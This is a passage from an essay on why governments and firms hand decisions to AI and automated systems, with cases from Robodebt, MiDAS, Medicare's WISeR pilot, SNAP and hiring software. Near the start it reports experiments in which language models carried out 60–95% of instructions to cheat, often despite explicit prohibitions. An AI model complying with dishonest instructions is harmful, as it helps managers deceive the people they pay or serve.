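In the first main study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned from one cent for reporting a 1 to six cents for reporting a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Those using the machine could write a rule stating what to report for each number, choose example data for it to learn from, or turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were nearly the same.

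| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A person who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly deny asking for a lie, but a person who turns a dial toward profit doesn't specify how the machine should pursue it. Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness makes people more comfortable with cheating. They also measured how participants felt about delegating but found no clear pattern, so the explanation remains unproven.

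The dial wasn't available for instructing people, so these two studies compare ways of giving instructions rather than machines with humans. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and they asked machines about as often as people. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to cheat slightly more often. The agents differed much more in whether they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it. A dishonest manager who uses a compliant system has less reason to worry about staff refusing.

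Vague goals may also reduce how much other people blame a manager. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a case in which one party told another to make money and the second chose to do it by hacking banks. They blamed the one who did the hacking more, whether that was the human or the AI. If a director tells a system to "reduce overpayments" and it starts refusing eligible families, people could likewise blame the director less than the system.

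### Bad news by machine, good news in person

Machiavelli advised princes to delegate unpopular measures and keep those that win favor for themselves. If managers delegate mainly to avoid blame, they should give machines the refusals, cuts and layoffs first and keep the pleasant decisions. Managers seeking legitimacy have no such reason to treat good and bad news differently, since critics can object to favoritism in approvals as much as to unfair refusals.

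Canada's visa tool approves low-risk tourists and leaves possible refusals to officers, which is the opposite of what the blame motive predicts. Cost and legal caution about automatic refusals explain that arrangement better. One program can't settle the question, but researchers could easily count approvals and refusals separately across many programs.

Openness is another clue to why an institution delegates. An agency that needs legitimacy has reason to announce its system and explain how it works, while a manager who wants to avoid blame benefits if nobody is sure who decided. That uncertainty may not protect managers for long. After Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated system for recovering welfare debts, a public inquiry blamed ministers and senior officials.

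### Copying the neighbors

Organizations may also delegate because others have. The classic evidence comes from American cities that began hiring by examination instead of giving jobs to supporters of the party in power. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983) traces the spread of these civil service rules from 1880 to 1935. Cities adopted the rules quickly where states required them. Elsewhere the rules spread gradually, and a city's characteristics, such as its size and share of immigrants, helped predict adoption in the early years but not later.

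Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters had problems the rules could help with, while late adopters adopted them because people by then expected a proper city government to have such rules. The change could also have occurred because the cities with the most to gain went first. The remaining cities would then be more alike, so their characteristics would predict adoption less well even if no city was copying another.

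In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, also published in 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations grow alike for three reasons. Governments and funders can require them to adopt the same practices. Managers who don't know what works copy organizations that seem successful. Professionals with the same training carry the same methods from one employer to the next. None of this necessarily makes an organization more effective. A welfare agency might buy a fraud-detection system because a federal grant requires one, because a respected neighboring state has one, or because its new director used one in her last job.

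Imitation can't explain who delegates first, because the first adopter has nobody to copy. If organizations do imitate each other, those with close ties to earlier adopters should delegate next, even if they have few cases and few critics. They should also tend to buy the same product as the earlier adopters, whether or not it suits them.

Separating imitation from legitimacy is difficult, since organizations often copy others to look respectable. DiMaggio and Powell thought organizations compete for legitimacy as well as customers. But Porter's explanation concerns pressure on a particular organization, which researchers can measure. For each agency and year, they could record its caseload, the lawsuits and hostile audits against it, and the share of similar agencies that already use a system. If Porter is right, an agency under attack should adopt a system within a few years, even if none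 of its peers has. Agencies that nobody has attacked should adopt systems once their peers do if imitation matters more.

The spread of "AI employees" still looks like the early years of civil service reform, when adopters' own characteristics helped predict who adopted the rules. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, 23% of managers said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational chart, and the practice was most common in large firms, technology and finance. If AI follows the same course, forecasts based on caseloads and scrutiny will work best for the early adopters and become less reliable as delegation spreads.

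## Which government decisions have gone to machines first, and about whom?

An agency may hand decisions to machines to save money, control staff, avoid blame or copy its neighbors. It may also try a new system first on people who can't cause it much trouble if the system goes wrong.

In a 1993 article, the political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram sorted the groups that policies affect by political power and public image. Veterans and the elderly have power and public sympathy, children have public sympathy but no power, and criminals have neither. Schneider and Ingram argued that politicians like to give benefits to veterans and burdens to criminals because doing either wins votes.

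Virginia Eubanks made a similar argument about software in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. She argued that governments try out automated tools in "low rights environments", where few people expect governments to answer for the results. After Indiana hired IBM in 2006 to automate its welfare applications, a missed phone call or an unsigned form could count as a "failure to cooperate". The state turned down about a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before.

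If she is right, we would expect agencies to automate decisions about weak groups earlier than decisions about strong ones, and mistakes about weak groups to last longer. The best-known scandals are mostly evidence about how long mistakes last.

### Three welfare systems and an exam

Australia's Robodebt system, which began in 2016, looked for welfare overpayments. It took the tax office's record of a person's yearly income, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

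Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Robodebt would average her earnings over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. She would then have to find old pay slips to prove otherwise. Staff had previously done much of this checking themselves, often by contacting employers.

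In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so the person who complained won the case but the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The government didn't stop treating averaging as sufficient proof until November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt based on it alone was unlawful. By then it had raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

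Software had a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. From 2013 the tax office used a risk model to choose which claims its officials should check, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The officials got no explanation of the score. They also applied a very harsh reading of the law. A parent who couldn't show that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill might have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

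Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in 2013, checked unemployment claims for fraud. When a claim didn't match an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount. Blake reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, and that 93% of the 22,000 fraud findings the state later reviewed didn't involve fraud. When staff had helped make the finding, the state's error rate was still about 44%. Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015 but didn't finalize a $20 million settlement, covering about 3,000 people, until 2024, according to Michigan Public.

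England canceled its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, during the pandemic in 2020, and the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades instead. The algorithm gave each school a spread of grades based on its recent results and its current students' earlier marks, then assigned those grades in the order teachers had ranked the students. A brilliant student at a school that never got top grades was therefore unlikely to get one. In small classes Ofqual relied more on teachers' estimates, which tended to help private schools. Students got their results on August 13 and protested in the streets, and on August 17 Ofqual replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' estimates.

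| System | Rule | People affected | Known error rate | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spread yearly income evenly over fortnights | About 433,000 welfare recipients | Every debt based only on averaging was unlawful | More than 3 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Model picked claims to check; small faults could cost the whole benefit | More than 40,000 recognized victims | No reliable overall figure | About 6 years |
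| MiDAS | Treated mismatches and silence as fraud | About 40,000 unemployed people | 93% of 22,000 reviewed findings | About 2 years, and 10 to a final settlement |
| A-level grades | School's past results plus teachers' ranking | A whole year group | 39% of grades below teachers' estimates | 4 days |

The 39% isn't really an error rate, because nobody sat the exams and teachers tend to grade generously. The Dutch figure is hard to define because many parents had made some small mistake, and the injustice was in how much they had to repay.

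The contrast in the last column fits the idea that mistakes about powerless people last longer. But the exam students had advantages besides more influential parents. They all got their results on the same morning, their schools knew which grades they had submitted, and universities were about to fill their places. Welfare letters arrive one at a time, and a person who gets one may well assume that she made the mistake. A fairer comparison would need a system that harmed well-connected people one by one, and Medicare's new program comes close.

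### Taxpayers came before claimants

There is less support for the claim that agencies automate decisions about weak groups first. The US tax authority began scoring returns to choose which ones to audit around 1970. In the Netherlands, computers were deciding student grants, traffic fines and income tax long before the benefits affair, and those decisions affect much of the population, including people with good lawyers. Britain's tax office has used a large data-matching system to choose its investigations since about 2010. Agencies seem to have automated these decisions early more because they had many similar cases to handle than because the people affected were weak.

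Agencies may be more willing to use crude rules on people with little power. Income tax depends mostly on a year's income, which employers report, so the data suit the tax office. Australian benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the same annual figures were misleading for the welfare office. Officials used them anyway and left claimants to prove the mistakes. A tax office would probably not treat a large company that way for three years.

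Outside pressure also played a part, though not always on behalf of the people affected. In 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register and claim benefits, and members of parliament demanded a tougher line on fraud. The tax office was harsh partly because of that demand. This resembles Porter's account of a body under pressure adopting strict rules, except that the scrutiny was about money wrongly paid out, and hardly anyone with power was asking whether the office had taken money back wrongly.

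### Counting American uses of AI

US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, which puts growth from 2024 at 105%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. The three sources broadly agree on the 2025 total but start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive starts from 1,757, while Brookings' figures imply about 2,130. The lower number is probably the total that the White House budget office first published in December 2024, before more reports came in.

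Neither percentage is a good measure of how fast agencies are adopting AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, not how much AI it used. Early in the year, The Washington Post's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* (2026) counted only active uses at the 29 agencies that had posted data by then.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
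|---|---|---|---|
| Government Executive | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Brookings | About 2,130 | 3,611 | 69% |
| The same, without NASA | About 2,110 | 3,186 | About 51% |
| The Washington Post, 29 agencies | 1,684 | 2,987 | 77% |

Brookings also found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or hadn't started. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, midsize ones 48, and small ones five. The fixed cost of a system may help explain this gap, although large agencies also do more kinds of work.

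The inventory labels 445 uses "high-impact", meaning AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. The previous administration's test also covered systems that "significantly influence" a decision. The narrower test can miss cases where AI effectively makes the decision, because an agency can say the system is only one input. Agencies ruled that 110 uses were not high-impact, though they would normally count as such. Among the uses Brookings could match between the two years, 32 lost the label, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that AI wasn't the principal basis for the decision.

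Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445, or 48%. Schneider and Ingram give veterans as an example of a powerful and popular group, so this is not what "weakest first" predicts. The department runs a huge hospital system, and its high-impact uses include summarizing patients' records and answering their calls. According to the Post, it is also developing a program to predict which veterans might attempt suicide. The same article describes new facial recognition at Homeland Security and systems that generate leads for the FBI. AI is reaching strong and weak groups at about the same time, but more of the tools meant to help people are going to veterans, and more of those meant to find people are used on suspects and immigrants. Schneider and Ingram's theory about benefits and burdens fits this better than Eubanks's idea about where governments experiment.

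### Food assistance as a test

The SNAP penalties that Congress passed in July 2025 are close to an experiment in outside pressure, because states used to pay none of the cost of benefits, whatever their error rates. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), a state will pay 5% of benefits if its error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if the rate is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is higher. For the first bill, a state can choose its 2025 or 2026 rate, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026).

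The steps give states a reason to buy error-finding software even if they think only that it might work. Suppose a state hands out $2 billion in benefits a year. At an error rate of 8.1% it owes $200 million, and at 7.9% it owes $100 million. West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for AI software to find errors, and Nevada paid about $1 million for the same product, made by SAS. If buying it raised the state's chance of getting under 8% by one percentage point, the expected saving would cover the price.

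The law has also made caseworkers more expensive for states. OPB reports that states' share of administrative costs rose from 50% to 75% in October 2026. If a case costs $15 to handle, the state's part rose from $7.50 to $11.25. States therefore have more to gain from any system that saves staff time.

The states with the worst error records have not clearly been the first to buy, though they should have been if pressure over errors drives the purchases. When the law passed, the latest national error rate was about 10.9%. Florida, which has approved $4 million for machine learning, was at about 15%, but Michigan was a little below the average and Nevada was just under 6%. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* (2026) gives that state's rate as 5.9%, close to Nevada's earlier rate, and its benefits director credited her teams' "commitment to accuracy".

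Nevada's purchase makes more sense if states care about the steps, because a state just under the line could lose a lot from a small rise in its rate. But four buyers are too few to establish this. Blake cites an estimate that 35 states could owe a share based on their 2025 rates, so most states face the same incentive, and a comparison a year from now would be much more useful.

The timing is better evidence that the penalties matter. David Knezek, Michigan's chief operating officer for health and human services, described the new tool while explaining how the state would meet the new federal requirements (Michigan Advance, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center likewise told Axios that the law had pushed states toward AI (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). Imitation and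 salesmanship probably contributed too. Garcia, in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*, reports that SAS lobbied Florida's lawmakers and that Deloitte, Gainwell and Anthropic are also offering states software to lower their error rates.

The early results are small. Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in possible errors, or less than $9 a case. Knezek called this "a massive improvement". Michigan hands out roughly $3 billion a year in food assistance, so at an error rate near 10% it would make about $75 million in errors in three months. The $150,000 is 0.2% of that. The true benefit may be several times larger, since an error caught at the start would otherwise repeat every month. SAS says its system helped Nevada find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. Michigan hasn't disclosed how often its tool flags a correct case, and Nevada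 says nobody has wrongly lost benefits.

Future error rates won't by themselves show whether West Virginia's new system reduces errors. The system won't be fully running until early 2027, but Ballotpedia already lists the state among the five whose rates fell most, with a drop of 2.74 percentage points. New Jersey's rate fell by 7.47 points. The American Public Human Services Association points out that the 2025 rates mostly reflect work done before the new law (APHSA, 2026). If West Virginia's rate falls again in 2027, the state and SAS will be tempted to credit the software for what may be an older trend.

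Officials in all these states say caseworkers still make the decisions. So the penalties have led states to use AI for more checking, but not yet to formally delegate decisions to it, which the merit-staff rule would limit anyway.

### Medicare's paid refusals

Traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance program for Americans over 65 and people with disabilities, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating someone. In January 2026 it began requiring permission for 13 services in six states, under a six-year trial called WISeR. The services include steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Medicare later postponed the requirement for two of the 13. Private companies use AI to help review the requests.

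A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays. Regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the company's decision. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) concluded that the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the companies. The health department had told GAO that the notice creating the program was only guidance and changed nobody's rights. GAO disagreed and said the department should have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect.

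The companies earn money when they refuse. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the payment for a refusal depends on what Medicare would usually have spent, a payment rate, a discount, and an adjustment for the quality of the company's decisions. Records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS show that a poor quality score reduces the payment by only 5% to 10%.

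A made-up example shows why this worries doctors. Suppose a company earns $200 for each injection it refuses if it has a perfect score, and $180 if it has the worst score. If it gets 1,000 requests and refuses 300 with a perfect score, it earns $60,000. If it refuses 400 with the worst score, it earns $72,000, which is $12,000 more despite the penalty.

The example leaves out CMS's other safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. CMS audits the decisions and can withhold payment from a company or remove it from the program. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and a company earns nothing for a refusal that a patient or doctor overturns on appeal. How much this last rule helps depends on how many people appeal. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* mentions a 2018 inspector general's report on private Medicare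 plans, which found that patients and doctors appealed only about 1% of refusals and that 75% of the appealed refusals were reversed. If WISeR turns out similarly, the companies would have to pay back very little.

The founder of Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma in the Medicare pilot, said its computers can approve a request but "under no circumstance" refuse one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*. Canada's visa tool is similar. An agency that wanted machines to take the blame for bad news would do the opposite.

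Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites early figures from the Post for Texas, where about 62% of requests passed at first and 84% passed after a physician had looked at the rest. The physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that hadn't passed, or about 58%. By the override test, they were making real decisions, at least in those early weeks. This may not be true elsewhere. EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington state, refused more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer's software wasn't ready, so the company planned to approve everything automatically until it was.

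Much of the harm so far has come from delay. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for an injection in his spine. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. The companies are supposed to answer requests within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Hospitals in Washington state said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

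CMS noticed some of this quickly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told one company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and asked Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Two companies blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. The letters don't show whether any patient missed needed care.

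WISeR applies to Medicare patients, who are old, numerous and likely to vote. Schneider and Ingram counted the elderly among the powerful groups, so weakness doesn't seem to be a condition for handing decisions to machines. The cost explanation fits WISeR much better, since CMS wants to spend less and pays the companies out of the savings. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts a small effect in the first year, so the savings may be modest at first. They will also be hard to measure, because Medicare capped its prices for skin substitutes, one of the services covered, on the day the program began.

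The scrutiny of WISeR reflects its patients' power. Within ten months, the program had drawn a GAO ruling, a lawsuit that opened its records, and a Senate vote on taking up its repeal, which failed 46 to 50. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, had waited more than three years for the government to concede. A House committee voted to cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled, and in early December 2026 the program was still running under a temporary spending law due to expire on December 11.

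### Choosing whom to check in Britain

Britain's welfare department is under a kind of pressure Porter would recognize. The national auditor has objected to its accounts every year since 1988–89 because of fraud and error, and the department has recently overpaid around a tenth of what it spends on Universal Credit. Thousands of its staff review claims, asking people for bank statements and other evidence. The department is now running a live test of a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims they review.

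Being chosen for a check affects claimants, even though it doesn't decide their benefits. The department says its staff make those decisions. Suppose staff find mistakes in 20 of 100 claims picked at random and in 40 of 100 picked by the model. The model has doubled the number of mistakes found, but 60 people with correct claims have still had to look for their bank statements. Whether that is fair depends partly on who the 60 are. The department already uses a model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments, and its own analysis, released in 2024, found that the model flagged people of different ages and nationalities at different rates.

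The department can use the test to answer this if it keeps reviewing some claims at random. Otherwise, staff would find mistakes mainly among the claims the model selected, and the results would seem to confirm that it had selected the right ones. The Dutch tax office also used its model only to choose whom to check.

### Armed forces

Some armed forces handed the decision to fire to machines decades ago. Porter's explanation would predict that armed forces keep their discretion, because they usually have a lot of public trust and few outsiders can scrutinize their decisions.

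Ships' missile defenses were automated because crews have so little time to respond. A missile flying just above the sea may come over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometers away. At 300 meters a second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 850 meters a second in 29. Once the crew has switched it on, the Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect a missile, assess whether it is a threat and shoot at it without further human approval. As in automated trading, a rival's speed limits the time available for a decision, so a ship's crew has less time if the other side buys faster missiles.

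Such systems make mistakes even when the people they endanger are on their operators' side. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, which relied heavily on automatic identification, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The army had strong reasons to correct the problem because the victims were American and allied airmen.

The need for speed explains less about why armies use AI to choose targets in advance. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using a system to identify militants and said that analysts checked each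 target independently. If the report is accurate, human approval had stopped working as a check because the army wanted many more targets than its analysts could produce, and the people on the list had no way to object.

The Pentagon doesn't have to report its uses of AI to the federal inventory, so its share of machine decisions is mostly guesswork. Government Executive reports that one supplier, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the administration then ordered federal agencies to drop the company's software.

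## Which companies and professions have delegated, and which hold out?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of employers said they had used it somewhere in the business, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, compared with 17.3% a year earlier. Large firms use it most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21.1% of those with five to nine. (The Bureau has since begun asking about "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, so the newest figures may not be fully comparable with the older ones.)

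Office industries use AI much more than farms and building sites do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports overall use of between 17% and 20% in the six months to early May. Use was 39.7% in the information industry, which includes software and publishing, and 33.9% in finance and insurance. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists agriculture, transportation and construction among the industries that lag nationally. Health care is close to the average, at 25.3% in the latest survey.

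Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used it. Yet nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, so most of these firms probably hadn't delegated much to it.

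These surveys all count AI users, not the decisions handed to AI. A restaurant that has a chatbot write its menu counts the same as an insurer that uses AI to refuse claims.

### Finishing a task and deciding a case

Anthropic tracks how people use its Claude models and calls a use automated when someone hands over a task with little further input, such as asking Claude to translate a document. In September 2025, it reported that 77% of uses were automated when businesses connected their own software to Claude, compared with about 50% in the Claude app. Anthropic (2026) found that the automated share of uses through these connections had fallen sharply by February 2026, although they were still far more likely than chats to run without a person. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Coding agents also split one job into many small requests, each labeled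 separately, so the fall may not mean that people took work back.

The design of a product affects how much people delegate. Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's freedom to make decisions from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool built for agents, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. To write a blog post, for example, people typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in the chat products but gave one instruction in Claude Code. An organization could therefore end up delegating more because it bought a different product.

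But we can't tell who makes a decision from whether the work counts as automated or collaborative. Translating a document counts as automated even though it doesn't decide anyone's case, and a loan officer who discusses an application with Claude for 13 rounds and then does whatever it recommends counts as collaborating. We have to look at particular kinds of work to find out who decides.

### AI developers hand over their own work

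Until about 2023, people at Anthropic wrote their own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how they then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and later let agents write and edit entire files. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

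Suppose the agents' output takes 20 hours to read, and an employee spends five. She sees a quarter of it, and the agents have effectively settled the rest unless something else checks it. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. There is also pressure for agents to ask people less often. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a human.

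Google DeepMind appears to have kept people more involved. In October 2026 AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Delegation could extend well beyond the remaining 12%, because a person can steer a change without reading the code.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from the same month, finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. But in late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI speeds up many steps of the research but the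 slowest steps take as long as before. Google may also be more cautious about this in a safety report than in an interview about its progress.

Choosing which experiment to run seems to require more judgment than coding. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested this choice on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran them all, so programming skill couldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 experts on each task. The model's efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. Someone still had to set the tasks, and deciding which questions are worth studying may be harder to hand over.

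Cost and accuracy explain well why AI labs delegate coding and research to agents. Faulty code often fails a test within minutes, so developers quickly learn whether an agent did the job. A lab that works slowly can also lose customers to its rivals. No court or legislature asked the labs to take people out of their research. Their engineers are experts too, but no license reserves coding for them, and many move up to supervising agents.

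When a company delegates work to AI, the people who lose most may be those it never hires, who can't object to the change as current employees can. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as agents took on more of the work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also describes reduced hiring but few layoffs.

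### Refusals in bulk

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the joint body of US state regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers and reported in 2025 that 84% used AI or machine learning. Its earlier surveys, which also counted firms that planned to use or explore it, found 88% among car insurers, 70% among home insurers and 58% among life insurers. This order fits the cost explanation, since car insurers handle many small claims while life insurers make fewer, larger decisions. Mortgage lenders adopted credit scores more slowly than credit card companies for a similar reason. But the survey totals include AI used for marketing and fraud detection, so we can't tell from them how many refusals came from software.

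Like a welfare office, a health insurer loses little from a wrongful refusal unless the person appeals. KFF, a health policy research group, found that insurers selling plans on the federal marketplace refused 19% of claims from doctors in their networks in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of refusals, and insurers upheld 56% of those appealed. So out of 1,000 refusals, patients appealed fewer than ten and insurers reversed at most about four. With so few reversals, an insurer could save money by using a system that refuses too often.

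A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusals of care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home, rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing doesn't prove that software caused the rise. The families of two patients who had died sued the company, accusing it of letting a program that predicts the length of a nursing-home stay override doctors. UnitedHealth says the program only guides care and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge let the families' contract claims go ahead.

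The law limits which decisions insurers can formally delegate. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, but software can still approve requests by itself. Medicare's WISeR program has a similar rule. These rules may have little effect if clinicians spend only seconds on each case.

Employers who screen job applicants rarely face such a rule. They also receive a growing number of applications, partly because applicants now use AI to write them. LinkedIn said in 2025 that its members were submitting about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year before.

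The recruiters surveyed by Neumann and colleagues mostly said they relied on their own judgment, but they could still have delegated a lot. Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job, software removes 970, and a recruiter reads the other 30 files and picks someone. She can truthfully say that she used her judgment, but the software made 970 of the 999 rejections, or about 97%.

The most important legal test of such software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. He was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday in 2023. The company answered that employers make the decisions and that it only supplies the tools.

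In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, so that a company that screens applicants for an employer can be liable for discrimination even though it never hires anyone. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join Mobley's age discrimination claim if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. The group could be very large. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period, though AI didn't necessarily decide all of them. In that order the court didn't rule on whether the software discriminates, and Workday can ask it to split up the group once there is more evidence.

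In both industries, delegation came first and most of the scrutiny later, the opposite of the order Porter's account predicts. The companies handle many cases and suffer little from their mistakes, which explains the delegation better. The people affected also have little power, mainly because each of them is alone. A surgeon rejected by screening software is as unlikely as a cleaner to learn why.

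Hiring is the best example so far of machines delivering the bad news while people deliver the good news, as we would expect if employers wanted to avoid blame. But nearly all applicants have to be refused, so employers who wanted to save time would do the same. Health insurers help to distinguish the two motives because they describe their software as a guide and insist that clinicians make the refusals. They would have little reason to do so if they mainly wanted a machine to blame.

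### How professions defend their work

Medicine has been much slower to delegate, even though doctors' offices use AI at least as much as other businesses. The sociologist Andrew Abbott offered a general explanation of such resistance in *The System of Professions* (1988). He argued that professions compete for control of particular kinds of work, and he called this control jurisdiction.

In Abbott's account, professional work has three parts: diagnosing a problem, reasoning about what to do, and treating it. The reasoning matters most for keeping control of the work. If the treatment follows from the diagnosis by a simple rule, a cheaper worker can apply the rule. If the reasoning looks like guesswork, outsiders doubt that it takes expertise. Professions are safest between these extremes, and they use their abstract knowledge to stay there, for example by redefining a routine complaint as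 a possible sign of something serious.

A profession also has to get other people to accept its claim to certain work. It appeals to public opinion, seeks legal protection such as licensing, and negotiates over who does what at work. When a rival appears, the profession can try to drive it out, divide the work with it, or supervise it, as doctors did with nurses. On this view, a doctor who signs off on an AI system's recommendation is supervising a rival in the same way.

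Sedasys, a machine Johnson & Johnson designed to sedate healthy patients during colonoscopies, fits this account. Using it reportedly cost $150 to $200, compared with up to $2,000 for an anesthesiologist. Anesthesiologists campaigned against it. The US drug regulator, the FDA, first rejected the machine, then approved it in 2013 on condition that an anesthesia professional was immediately available, which reduced the savings. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016 because of poor sales.

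### Better diagnoses, narrow permissions

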